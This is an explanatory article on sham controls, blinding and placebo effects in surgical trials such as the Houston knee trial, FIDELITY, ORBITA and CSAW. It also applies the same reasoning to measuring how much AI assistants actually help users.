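# Sham Controls and Blinded Comparisons: Telling Felt Benefit from Real Benefit

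## What is mixed together when someone says a treatment or an assistant helped?

A sham control is an imitation of a treatment or tool that looks the same to the person receiving it but lacks the part that is supposed to help. It may be a pill without the drug, an operation without the repair, or an AI aid that gives random advice. Blinding means keeping patients, users, raters or assessors from knowing which treatment or system is involved. Medical researchers use both methods because people often report improvement after treatments that do nothing, and researchers who study AI assistants have begun to use them for the same reason. Together, the methods measure how much of a reported benefit remains when everyone has the same expectations.

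Eutimo Perez Jr. had osteoarthritis, a disease that breaks down the cartilage in the joints, and rated his knee pain "worse than 10" on a scale from zero to ten. He joined a trial of arthroscopic surgery, in which a surgeon uses a thin viewing scope to scrape or flush the joint. The surgeons gave him an anaesthetic and cut his skin so that the knee would look operated on, but they did nothing to the joint itself. When ABC News reported his case in *Knee Surgery No Better Than Placebo* in July 2002, he had been free of pain for more than two years.

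Ursie Hart, who has ADHD, began using a chatbot as a companion in June 2025, when she was "in a very bad place", according to BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026). It kept her company on trips to the shops and told her what to buy for dinner. By February 2026, when OpenAI retired the version of ChatGPT she relied on, she had made friends and reconnected with her family.

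Both accounts are good evidence that the person feels better, but neither identifies the cause. The trial's records show that Perez's long improvement followed an operation that lacked its active part. He put it down to belief ("It's a mental thing"), but the pain may also have been due to ease on its own, since he joined the trial when it was extreme. Nobody knows how people similar to Hart fared without a chatbot, or with one that had nothing useful to offer. She has collected testimony from 160 other users, but the same unmeasured causes could have contributed to every account. Some help can be recognized without a trial. For example, one woman with severe dyslexia told the BBC that she used the chatbot to read labels in shops, which a placebo effect could hardly explain.

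Unlike Hart's recovery, software work can be timed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks in code they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed the tools had saved them time, overestimating the effect by 40 percentage points on average. People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a short standard exercise 56% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%) but estimated their gain at about 35%.

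The 19% figure describes tools from the first half of 2025. In a second experiment, reported by METR (2026) in February, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR distrusts this estimate because many developers stayed out of the study rather than do half their work without AI, but it thinks the tools probably do save time. The earlier mismatch between how fast developers felt and how fast they worked is still a reason for caution about self-reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the mismatch, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much value AI had added to their work.

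### The causes of feeling better

Most of the vocabulary for these causes comes from medicine. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (Karjalainen, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2022) divides any change after an operation into two parts. The specific effect is the benefit caused by the active part of the operation, such as the repair of a torn tendon. A trial measures it by subtracting the result in the group that had the sham operation from the result in the group that had the real one. Nonspecific effects are all other causes of reported improvement.

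The placebo effect, one of the nonspecific effects, is change caused by the psychology of receiving a treatment. Researchers measure it by subtracting the result in an untreated arm from the result in the sham arm. One source is expectancy, a person's belief before or during use about how much the treatment or tool will help. Karjalainen and colleagues name conditioning and the contact between patient and caregiver as other sources.

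The remaining nonspecific effects are unrelated to the ritual of treatment. Colds clear up and injuries mend on their own, and patients also get other care at the same time. *When the placebo effect is not an effect* (Harris, 2021) describes how surgeons compared a new bone-growth protein with a traditional bone graft for shin bones that had failed to heal. The fractures healed in 75% of cases with the protein and 84% with the graft, and the surgeons judged the two equally effective. But every patient had also received a metal nail inside the bone, and nails alone produce similar healing rates, so the protein and the graft may both have added nothing.

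Regression to the mean, which is less intuitive, is the tendency of people enrolled at their worst to score better later without any treatment. *Comparison of veterinary drugs and veterinary homeopathy* traces the idea to Francis Galton in 1886. Harris explains it with arthritic knees, whose pain varies widely from week to week. If a trial admits only people who are in severe pain that day, the group's average pain will later fall whatever the doctors do, while some of the people they turned away will be in severe pain by then. He also retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a flight instructor who noticed that cadets flew worse after praise and better after being shouted at, and concluded that shouting worked. In both cases, the cadets were returning to their usual standard.

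Waiting removes much of this effect. In *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) found four trials on high blood pressure, three of which had made patients wait four to eight weeks between entering the study and being assigned to a group. Blood pressure in those trials then changed very little from its starting values, which the reviewers attributed to the wait.

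Doctors and journalists often call everything that happens after a dummy treatment "the placebo effect". Strictly, that total is the placebo response, and the placebo effect is only the share that the dummy caused. In 2018, 29 placebo researchers endorsed this distinction in a consensus statement, which Kirsch quotes in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*. Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the website of the medical journal BMJ for "the placebo effect" in 2008 and found that 90% of the articles confused the two, a mistake Harris admits to making in his own book.

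### Hiding who received what

A sham is a fair comparison only if people can't tell it from the real treatment, and several people in a trial could reveal the difference or be influenced by it. Patients who think they had the real treatment may expect more benefit, or exaggerate their progress to please the doctor. Providers may unintentionally treat the two groups differently. Assessors, who score the outcome, may see what they expect to see. Trials therefore blind each role separately, and some can blind only a few. *Feasibility of Repeated Patient-Reported Outcome Collection and Trial Design Implications* describes a small trial of extra education and counselling for adolescents with congenital heart disease. Patients and clinicians knew who was getting the extra support, and only the statistician was blinded. The patients also filled in the outcome questionnaires, so they were the assessors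 too. Similarly, the person who rates an AI assistant is usually the user who hopes to benefit from it.

Before blind trials existed, doctors gave placebos to soothe patients, not to compare treatments. *The Placebo Prescription*, a New York Times Magazine article from January 2000, quotes an 1811 medical dictionary that defined a placebo as something "given more to please than to benefit the patient".

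Surgeons once treated angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, by tying off two arteries in the chest, hoping to send more blood to the heart. 90% of patients said it helped. In an early sham comparison, the Seattle cardiologist Leonard Cobb made the incisions in some patients without tying the arteries, and the sham operations were just as successful. The 90% rate was therefore compatible with the procedure having no specific effect. Cobb's 1959 paper has the phrase "double-blind technic" in its title (cited in Kent's *Placebo surgery*), and surgeons soon dropped the procedure.

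A surgeon cannot stay blind during an operation, but he doesn't need to know whether it will be real or a sham until just before it starts. Bruce Moseley, who began the series of knee trials that Perez later joined, found out by opening an envelope in the operating room, so he could not give away the answer to the patient beforehand.

### A sum with four parts

For treatments and assistants alike, the causes fit into one line:

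**reported benefit = help + presentation + label or expectation + what would have happened anyway**

This equation is a bookkeeping device adapted from the surgical decomposition of Karjalainen and colleagues, not an established formula. Help is the specific effect. The last term collects natural recovery, regression to the mean and other care. The two middle terms split the placebo effect because an experimenter can change the wording of an AI assistant's answer independently of the name above it, which is hard to do with an operation. The presentation effect is the change in a rating caused by length, formatting, tone or flattery when the substance is the same. The label effect is the change caused only by what people are told about the source. It shares a term with expectancy because a label works mainly by raising or lowering expectations. The left-hand side is a report, which can be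 wrong. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* warns that people sometimes only imagine that their symptoms have improved.

Krogsbøll and colleagues separated these three parts using data from 37 trials with 2,900 patients, each with an untreated arm, a placebo arm and an active arm. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So 24% of the improvement in treated patients would have happened anyway, another 20% came with the placebo, and the treatment accounted for the rest, a little over half. The shares differ a great deal between conditions. Untreated people with nausea improved 45% as much as treated people, while untreated people with insomnia did not improve. The 20% is also uncertain, because untreated patients know they are getting nothing and may feel deprived, which affects their answers.

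An invented example shows all four parts. Suppose that a chatbot coaches people through stress at work, that people sign up in a bad week, and that after a month they report feeling 20 points better on a 100-point scale. An experimenter randomly assigns new volunteers to one of these groups:

- Some get nothing for a month, and improve by 8 points.
- Some get a sham coach with the same name and the same warm, well laid-out messages, but no usable advice. They improve by 15.
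- Some get the real coach, but the experimenter describes it as a filler program that should have no effect. They improve by 16.
- Some get the real advice under its real description, in short plain messages. They improve by 17.
- The rest get the full product and improve by 20, as before.

| Design | Comparison | Part it isolates | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated arm | Change in people who got nothing | What would have happened anyway | 8 |
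| Sham arm | Real coach minus sham coach | Help | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Swapped label | Same messages under two descriptions | Label or expectation | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| Adjustment for style | Same advice, polished minus plain | Presentation | 20 − 17 = 3 |
| Hidden name | Two assistants side by side, neither named | No single part: removes the label and leaves help mixed with presentation | 5 + 3 = 8 for this coach |

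The parts add up to 20, and a quarter of what the satisfied user reports comes from the advice. The placebo effect is the sham arm minus the untreated arm, 15 − 8 = 7, which equals the 3 points for presentation plus the 4 for the label. It can't be calculated without an untreated arm. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016) had this problem in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* because none of the ten sham-controlled trials they reviewed had included one.

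Hiding a coach's name doesn't remove the effect of presentation. Suppose a rival coach gives slightly better advice, worth 6 points, in messages so plain that presentation adds nothing. A user who compares the two unnamed coaches side by side will tend to prefer the one worth 8 points, some of which come from presentation, and so choose the worse advice. Researchers therefore also adjust for style, either by rewriting answers to the same length and format or by statistically estimating how much length and formatting sway raters and subtracting that effect.

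This arithmetic depends on two assumptions. One is that the parts add up, meaning each has the same effect whatever the others are doing. This may not be true. People who believe in the stress coach might practise its exercises more, in which case some of the label's 4 points come from the advice. The experimenter can test this by adding a group that gets the sham coach under the "filler program" description. If the parts add up, that group should improve by 11 points, 4 fewer than the other sham users. If it improves by 14, the label adds only 1 point without real advice behind it. A balanced placebo design tests every combination of what people receive and what they are told they receive. *The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome*, the protocol of a depression trial, has a related design. It combines each of two explanations of the illness with each of two kinds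 of treatment, and adds a group that gets neither an explanation nor treatment, to show the natural course.

The other assumption is that the blinding works. If many sham users notice that the coach never offers any advice, they will expect less benefit, and the sham group might improve by 13 points instead of 15. The experimenter would then attribute 7 points of improvement to the advice when its real effect was 5. Researchers can check the blinding by asking participants which version they think they received, but Karjalainen and colleagues found that only 13 of 62 placebo-controlled surgical trials had measured whether it succeeded.

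## What happened when surgeons only pretended to operate?

Eutimo Perez was one of 180 patients in a trial at the Houston Veterans Affairs Medical Center. American surgeons were then performing more than 650,000 arthroscopies a year on arthritic knees, at roughly $5,000 each. About half the patients in studies without a comparison group reported relief, but nobody had evidence that the procedure cured or slowed arthritis. The Houston trial, which Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, tested how much of the relief came from the work inside the joint.

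### The Houston knee trial

The patients were 75 or younger, and their pain averaged at least 4 out of 10 even after at least six months of the fullest medical treatment. The researchers sorted them by the severity of their arthritis, so that each arm would have a similar mix, then assigned them at random. In the lavage arm (61 patients), the surgeon flushed the joint with at least 10 litres of fluid. In the débridement arm (59), he also shaved rough cartilage, removed loose debris and trimmed torn pieces of the meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the knee. The other 60 had the sham.

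One surgeon performed every operation, real and sham. For the sham he made three cuts in the skin, each a centimetre long, asked for all the usual instruments and moved the knee about as though a scope were inside it. No instrument entered the joint. The team splashed salt water to imitate the sound of flushing, in case the patient remembered the operation despite the sedatives. The patient stayed in the operating room for as long as a real débridement takes and spent the night in hospital, where the nurses didn't know which procedure each patient had received. Everyone then got the same walking aids, exercises and painkillers. Staff who didn't know the assignments measured the results at seven visits over two years, without the surgeon's involvement. Sham patients were no more likely than the others to guess that their operation was a sham.

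| Average result | Sham | Lavage | Débridement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain at one year (0–100, higher is worse) | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| Knee pain at two years | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Arthritis pain before the procedure (0–100, higher is worse) | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Arthritis pain at two years | 52.5 | 56.7 | 54.0 |
| Walking and stairs before the procedure (seconds) | 48.5 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
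| Walking and stairs at one year | 45.6 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| Walking and stairs at two years | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |

At two years, the main end point, the three groups' average knee pain scores were within about 2 points of each other on a 100-point scale, while individual scores varied by ten times as much. The sham patients' arthritis pain, measured on a separate scale, fell by almost 12 points in the first two weeks and was still 7 points below its starting level at two years. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the pretence caused that improvement.

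The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on patients' opinions, so they timed patients walking 30 metres and going up and down a flight of stairs as fast as they could. Débridement patients were slower than sham patients at two weeks (56.0 seconds against 48.3) and at one year (52.5 against 45.6). This is weak evidence that débridement did harm, because those patients were already 3.6 seconds slower before surgery and the researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the dozens of comparisons they made. But the times provide no evidence that surgery helped.

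A trial can miss a real difference, especially with only 60 patients in each arm, so Moseley and colleagues worked out how large a benefit their data could rule out. For each of their six scales, they estimated the smallest change that a patient would notice. They got one estimate by asking patients whether they felt the same, somewhat better or much better than before surgery and matching the answers to changes in score. They got another from the scale's measurement error, included values from earlier studies, and took the midpoint of the range. The results were 13.5 points for knee pain, 10 points for arthritis pain and 4.5 seconds for the timed test.

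They then checked whether the 95% confidence interval for each difference between surgery and sham included a benefit of that size. At two years, for example, débridement patients had 1.5 points more arthritis pain than sham patients, and the interval ran from 10.8 points worse to 7.7 points better, which excludes a 10-point benefit. In 72 of the 84 comparisons, the interval excluded a benefit of the specified size. In one of the exceptions, arthritis pain at 18 months, the interval reached 14.3 points in favour of débridement. The abstract's claim that the intervals "exclude any clinically meaningful difference" is therefore a little too strong. Averages can also hide a minority of patients who gained a lot.

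An earlier double-blind trial described by Moseley and colleagues shows why it matters to compare the groups. Researchers flushed some knees with 3 litres of fluid and others with only 250 millilitres, and both groups reported better function a year later. The researchers took this as proof that lavage works, although the groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome at any point.

The Houston patients were nearly all men because the hospital treated veterans. The results also all depended on one surgeon's skill, though he was experienced and was also the surgeon for a professional basketball team. A more serious limit is that 44% of eligible patients refused to take part.

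### Trimming a torn meniscus

Some surgeons objected to scraping arthritic knees but still believed in trimming a torn meniscus. Even in the Houston trial, the surgeon removed the torn part of a lavage patient's meniscus if he found a mechanically important, unstable tear, because surgeons generally agreed that leaving it was wrong. FIDELITY, a trial at five clinics in Finland, tested the trimming operation, called arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, on milder and very common tears caused by wear in middle age.

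The Finnish team enrolled 146 patients between 2007 and 2012. *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy for a Degenerative Meniscus Tear Is Not Cost Effective* lists the entry rules. Patients had to be 35 to 65 years old and have had symptoms for more than three months despite conventional treatment without surgery. The team excluded people whose trouble began with an injury, whose knee had locked and would not straighten, or who had clear arthritis on an X-ray.

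Every patient first had a diagnostic arthroscopy, in which the surgeon looked inside the joint to confirm the tear. Patients were then randomly assigned to have the tear trimmed (70) or to have a sham operation (76). In the sham, as a physician describes in Sensible Medicine's *Bravery (and Humility) is Needed to do Proper Medical Science*, the surgeon pushed a motorised shaver with no blade hard against the outside of the kneecap, ran the suction and kept the patient in the room for the usual time. Because both groups had an arthroscopy, the comparison tests only the trimming and can't show whether the rest of the procedure does any good.

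The team published its first results in 2013. A year after the operation, most patients in both groups were satisfied with their knee and thought it was better than before, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finnish research to revolutionise indications for knee surgery*. A surgeon who followed only his own meniscectomy patients would have seen this satisfaction and had no reason to doubt the operation.

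The ten-year results appeared as a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 April 2026. HealthDay (2026) reported the letter's figures, which cover 64 of the 70 surgery patients and 69 of the 76 sham patients. Surgery patients scored 9.4 points worse than sham patients on a questionnaire about meniscus symptoms and 5.1 points worse on a general knee score, both out of 100. They also rated their pain after exercise 0.86 points higher out of ten. X-rays showed that arthritis had progressed in 81% of surgery patients and 70% of sham patients. Of the surgery group, 12% later had a knee replacement or an operation to realign the shin bone, compared with 4% of the sham group.

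The evidence against a worthwhile average benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm. The 12% and 4% correspond to about eight people and three, and the difference in arthritis narrowly missed statistical significance, according to Sensible Medicine. Teppo Järvinen, the Helsinki orthopaedics professor who ran the trial, is less cautious. In an interview, *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery*, he argued that observational studies had long linked the operation to faster arthritis and that the trial adds randomised evidence for that link.

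Knee surgeons objected within hours, mostly to the newspaper coverage. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee (BASK, 2026) called the follow-up a legitimate and important contribution, and repeated its 2019 advice that surgery should not be the first treatment for tears of this kind. It complained that patients with other kinds of tear would read the headlines and refuse operations that could help them.

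BASK is clearly right on two points. FIDELITY excluded people who had torn a meniscus in a fall or a twist, many of whom are young and have no arthritis. It also tested only trimming, the removal of torn tissue. Surgeons often prefer to stitch a younger patient's meniscus back together, and a trial of trimming can't show whether stitching works. Järvinen concedes that his trial doesn't directly cover injuries, but he points to a large cohort study and two randomised trials in which trimming a recent or traumatic tear was not meaningfully better than structured exercise. Patients in these comparisons knew which treatment they had. If people expect more from an operation than from exercise, this should bias the results towards surgery, which makes the lack of a meaningful benefit more convincing.

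BASK is less convincing about patients who still have symptoms after physiotherapy. It considers surgery an option for them, especially if a loose flap of meniscus makes the knee occasionally catch or lock. But FIDELITY's patients had also failed to improve with nonsurgical treatment, and some of them had catching or locking. Only 28% of the surgery group and 41% of the sham group reported complete relief from these symptoms throughout the first year, according to the University of Helsinki's *Arthroscopic knee surgery does not cure sensations of knee catching or locking*. Patients with a loose flap may still be a distinct group, but someone would have to show that surgery helps them.

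According to a 2014 letter that BASK also cites, 67% to 80% of the participants had worn cartilage when the surgeon looked inside, though their X-rays were clear. Perhaps these knees were too worn for trimming to help. If so, we can learn little from the trial about people with an isolated tear, but a doctor who chooses patients by X-ray will also operate on many knees with this kind of wear.

In a letter to *The Guardian*, BASK complained that the ten-year results were published as correspondence, which had not gone through rigorous peer review. That is a fair reason to want the full data, but the researchers had published their *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments*, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

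### Stents with and without medication

Real operations sometimes work better than sham ones. The best evidence of this comes from angina, the condition treated in Leonard Cobb's 1959 trial of artery-tying. Cardiologists now treat angina with percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. They thread a thin tube through an artery, usually from the wrist, to the narrowed vessel in the heart, open the narrowing, and leave a small metal scaffold, called a stent, to keep it open. PCI has a much better rationale than tying arteries, and patients commonly report relief, but until 2017 nobody had compared it with a sham in a blinded trial.

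Two British trials, ORBITA and ORBITA-2, gave different answers. *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* reported the first, and *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

| | ORBITA | ORBITA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 200 | 301 |
| Drugs for angina | Six weeks of intensive adjustment before the procedure | Stopped on entry, restarted only if needed |
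| Follow-up | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Main outcome | Gain in treadmill time | Daily symptom score |
| Result on the main outcome | Stent 16.6 seconds ahead (95% interval −8.9 to 42.0) | 2.9 with a stent, 5.6 with the sham (lower is better) |
| Treadmill time, stent minus sham | As above | 59.5 seconds (16.0 to 103.0) |

In ORBITA, doctors spent six weeks getting patients onto the best possible medication before the real or sham procedure. Exercise time then rose by 28 seconds in the stent group and 12 in the sham group, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ in angina frequency or quality of life either. Heart scans under stress did show a small but significant improvement in blood supply after the real procedure, but patients couldn't feel it.

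In ORBITA-2, patients at 14 hospitals stopped their angina medication and recorded their symptoms every day on a smartphone app. After two weeks, the researchers withdrew anyone who had reported no angina. They also required evidence that a narrowed artery was restricting blood flow. In the operating room, patients wore headphones playing music, and staff sedated them until they no longer responded to voice or touch. A computer assigned each patient to a stent or a sham procedure only after sedation. Sham patients stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes. The operator and the research staff who had been in the room had no further contact with the patients.

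For the next 12 weeks, each patient got a daily score that started at zero and rose with the number of angina attacks and the amount of medication taken. The average was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with the sham. Stent patients had 0.3 attacks a day, compared with 0.7 for sham patients. At the end, about 40% of stent patients were free of angina, compared with 15% of sham patients. The two groups took similar amounts of medication, so the difference did not come from drugs.

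Rajkumar and colleagues attribute the contrast to the drugs in the first trial. Angina tablets and stents relieve the same symptom, so a stent has less left to relieve once the tablets have removed much of it. Consistent with this, a stent alone added about 60 seconds on the treadmill, while a single angina drug at full dose adds 48 to 55 seconds. The cardiologists conclude that official guidance, which reserves stents for people whom drugs have failed to help, may favor the patients with the least to gain.

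The trials also conflict less than they appear to. ORBITA's confidence interval for the gain in treadmill time went up to 42 seconds and ORBITA-2's started at 16, so a true gain of 30 seconds would be compatible with both. ORBITA's main outcome was exercise time, whereas ORBITA-2 counted angina attacks, had more patients and followed them for longer. Drugs are probably the main reason the results differ, but these design differences may have contributed.

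Stents also gave only partial relief. In ORBITA-2, 59% of stent patients still had some angina, close to the 61% in ORBITA, although scans showed that blood supply had returned nearly to normal in both trials. Four patients in the stent group had heart attacks related to the procedure and two had strokes. The sham group had no strokes or procedure-related heart attacks, but six of its patients had spontaneous heart attacks, compared with none in the stent group. The American College of Cardiology noted in *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* that these numbers are too small to show which course is safer. The trial supports stents as a treatment for symptoms, which is all it was designed to test.

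### How often surgery beats a sham

Four trials are too few to show what is typical. In *To what extent are surgery and invasive procedures effective beyond a placebo* (2015), Jonas, Crawford and colleagues, including Moseley, collected 55 randomised trials with a sham arm, covering 3,574 patients. They could pool 39 of the trials, and in these the real procedure beat the sham by a modest 0.34 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.20 to 0.49).

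The advantage of real surgery over sham surgery depended heavily on the condition. It was 0.65 standard deviations for acid reflux and 0.52 for weight loss, although the weight loss estimate was barely significant. For painful conditions such as bad backs and arthritic joints, the advantage was only 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero. Sham patients in the pain trials improved 78% as much as patients who had the real procedure, compared with 57% in the reflux trials. But in nine pain trials that counted how many patients responded instead of averaging their scores, patients were 1.6 times as likely to respond to the real procedure as to the sham.

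The overall average probably overstates the benefit of surgery. In trials with 100 or more patients, the advantage was only 0.15 and no longer significant, and the spread of results suggested that small trials with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. Only 23 of the 55 trials had adequately hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients. Jonas and colleagues also included only procedures for symptoms, and researchers are more likely to run sham trials of operations whose benefit is in doubt. Nobody runs a sham trial of removing a burst appendix, so these figures don't apply to surgery as a whole.

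The 2024 review *Placebo Control and Blinding in Randomized Trials of Procedural Interventions*, by Rajkumar, Thomas and colleagues, compared 72 blinded, placebo-controlled trials with 55 unblinded trials of the same procedures for the same conditions. On exercise outcomes, the unblinded trials reported effects larger by 0.59 standard deviations. Exercise time is partly subjective because patients decide when to get off the treadmill, and those who know they have a new stent may keep going longer. The blinded trial ORBITA-2 found a gain of 60 seconds, well short of the 96 seconds that an unblinded trial had attributed to simple balloon treatment three decades earlier, before stents came into use.

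### Is it right to stage an operation?

The objection to all these trials is that a doctor normally exposes a patient to risk only for the sake of that patient's health, whereas people in a sham arm accept cuts and sedation mainly for the benefit of future patients. Unlike a dummy pill, which is almost free of risk, an imitation operation can cause serious harm. In ORBITA, the wire that cardiologists used to measure pressure in the artery caused complications in four sham patients, who then needed stents. Three others in the sham arm suffered major bleeding. Some shams are more invasive than those for knees and hearts. In trials of brain surgery for Parkinson's disease, which Jonas and colleagues include in their review, surgeons drilled partway through the skulls of sham patients.

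The staging also troubles people, because surgeons who call for instruments they don't intend to use are putting on a performance for a patient who trusts them.

Consent answers part of this. In Houston, patients had to write in their own chart that they might get only placebo surgery, that this would mean no surgery on the joint, and that "This placebo surgery will not benefit my knee arthritis." Someone who has written that and agreed not to know which group they are in has not been tricked in the ordinary sense. Of the 324 eligible patients, 144 declined, which suggests that people understood the offer and felt free to refuse it. More than half volunteered, although the commentator for Sensible Medicine suspects that Americans would rarely do so because they assume the doctor already knows the operation works.

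Telling patients that they might receive sham surgery can make a trial's results harder to generalize. The patients who agreed to take part were younger than those who refused and had more severe arthritis. Moseley and colleagues suggest that some volunteers may have been so sure of the operation that they would accept a one-in-three chance of not getting it, which could have made them unusually responsive to a placebo. The comparison between the three groups is still fair because they all came from the same pool of volunteers. It is harder to know how the patients who refused would have done, since their doubts could have made any treatment, real or sham, seem less effective.

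Another part of the reply is that most patients who join a surgical trial would otherwise be candidates for the real operation, which is usually riskier than its imitation. In Houston, patients in the surgery arms had a general anaesthetic and a breathing tube, while sham patients breathed for themselves under sedation. The whole trial had two minor complications and no deaths. If nobody runs the trial, surgeons go on exposing hundreds of thousands of people a year to the risks of an operation that may do nothing. The FIDELITY results suggest that some of those people may end up worse off. The commentator in Sensible Medicine, who dislikes the word "sham", argues that it should apply to the operation itself if the operation can't beat its imitation.

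This reply is strongest when surgery aims to relieve symptoms, waiting does patients no lasting harm and the sham procedure is mild. Belief is much less likely to affect whether patients die than how they feel, so an ordinary randomised trial can often test surgery meant to save lives without a sham. To protect patients in ORBITA-2, the trial team was available at any hour and put them back on medication according to fixed rules if their angina returned. Patients with intolerable pain could learn which procedure they had received, and one patient in the sham group needed to. After 12 weeks, the researchers told everyone their group and returned them to normal care.

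Moseley and colleagues argue that the critical ethical question in sham surgery trials is the choice of placebo. A gentler sham puts patients at less risk but gives them more clues that the operation was fake. A Houston patient who remembered lying awake without a breathing tube might have worked out that he was in the sham arm. If many patients worked this out, the trial would have exposed them to risk for an unreliable comparison.

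## Did the pretence itself relieve the patients?

The sham patients in Houston still had less arthritis pain two years after their operation than before it. There was no untreated group, so nobody can say whether the pretence relieved them. The improvement could have come from anything that happened to both the real and sham groups.

A trial that compares an operation only with a sham can't show whether the sham itself relieved the patients. In an invented example, surgeons test a useless operation on two complaints. One is a shoulder strain that heals by itself within a year and that a sham operation doesn't help. The other is a chronic back pain that never heals by itself but that a sham operation relieves through belief alone. In both trials, average pain falls from 7 out of 10 to 4 after either the real operation or the sham. Regression to the mean would give the same figures if the patients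 had enrolled during a bad spell. To tell these cases apart, the surgeons need a third group that they leave untreated. Its pain would also fall to 4 in patients with the strain, but would stay at 7 in patients with the back pain.

Henry Beecher's 1955 review *The Powerful Placebo* did much to spread the belief that dummy treatments reliably help. Beecher credited the placebo with all the improvement in the placebo arm (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*). Even by that generous measure, some of his results were modest. In one trial he cited, all nine soldiers who took methadone reported satisfactory pain relief, compared with two of the nine who took a placebo, and those two might have felt better anyway (*Placebos in clinical care*).

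### How much of the change after surgery is placebo effect?

Karjalainen and colleagues pooled 100 randomised trials of surgery and concluded that nonspecific effects made up 67% of the change after an operation (95% interval 61% to 73%). For each sham-controlled trial, they divided the improvement in the sham group by the improvement in the group that had the real operation, then averaged these ratios across trials. If sham patients gained 6 points and surgery patients gained 9, the ratio was 0.67. The ratios ranged from 1% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular operation.

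The 67% includes natural recovery and every other cause of improvement except the repair. To isolate the placebo effect, the reviewers needed trials with both a sham group and a group that had no operation, and only three of the 100 had both. In those three trials, with 556 patients, the sham groups did better than the groups without an operation by a pooled 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.51. On a ten-point pain scale with a typical standard deviation of 2 points, that is about a quarter of a point, and the interval runs from half a point worse to one point better. Sham patients across all the trials improved by 0.74 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.13 would account for less than a fifth of their improvement.

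Because there were only three trials, the reviewers also estimated the effect indirectly. An unblinded trial that compares surgery with no surgery measures the effect of the repair plus the placebo effect, whereas a sham-controlled trial of the same operation measures the effect of the repair alone. The difference between them estimates the placebo effect. The reviewers had both kinds of trial for 15 pairings of an operation with a condition, 69 trials in all. Benefits were on average only 0.09 standard deviations smaller in the sham-controlled trials, with an interval from 0.35 smaller to 0.17 larger.

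The two exceptions were a sling that surgeons fit to prevent urine leakage and vertebroplasty, in which doctors inject cement into a fractured vertebra. Unblinded trials of vertebroplasty reported about one standard deviation more benefit than sham-controlled trials did, a very large gap. The vertebroplasty researchers measured their main outcomes early, about a month after the procedure.

Patients who had no operation often got other care, such as exercise or injections, and Karjalainen and colleagues count any placebo effect of that care among the other nonspecific effects. The 0.13 is therefore an estimate of how much more a pretend operation relieves people than ordinary care does. Its advantage over no treatment could be larger. Sham trials tend to test doubtful operations, which raises the 67%, as does the choice of conditions that often improve on their own.

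### A shoulder trial with an untreated group

Surgeons in England performed 2,523 shoulder decompressions in 2000 and 21,355 in 2010. The operation removes a spur of bone and some soft tissue from under the tip of the shoulder blade, on the theory that they rub against the tendons when the arm moves. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, compared it with a sham operation and with no treatment.

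The researchers randomly assigned 313 patients at British hospitals to the three groups. All had been in pain for at least three months and had already tried exercise therapy and a steroid injection. In the sham operation, the surgeon put the patient under general anaesthetic, looked inside the joint, rinsed it and made an extra cut to mimic the real operation, but removed no tissue. Patients in the untreated group saw a shoulder specialist once, three months after joining. All patients rated their pain and function on the Oxford Shoulder Score, from 0 (worst) to 48 (best).

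| Average Oxford Shoulder Score | Real operation | Sham operation | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| At six months | 32.7 | 34.2 | 29.4 |
| At one year | 38.2 | 38.4 | 34.3 |

The untreated patients gained about 4 points in six months and 9 in a year. Patients in the real-operation group gained 13 in a year, so the untreated group improved roughly two-thirds as much. That fraction is probably a little too high, because by then a quarter of the untreated group had not kept to their assignment, and some had chosen to have the operation.

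Real surgery did no better than the sham. *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement*, a Finnish study, reached the same conclusion two years after the same operation. But at six months, sham patients in CSAW scored 4.2 points better than untreated ones (interval 1.8 to 6.6), after adjustment for age, sex and starting score. Beard and colleagues called this difference clinically unimportant because they had decided beforehand that 4.5 points was the smallest difference worth having. That conclusion is too firm, because the interval includes differences well above 4.5. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, three times the average that Karjalainen and colleagues found.

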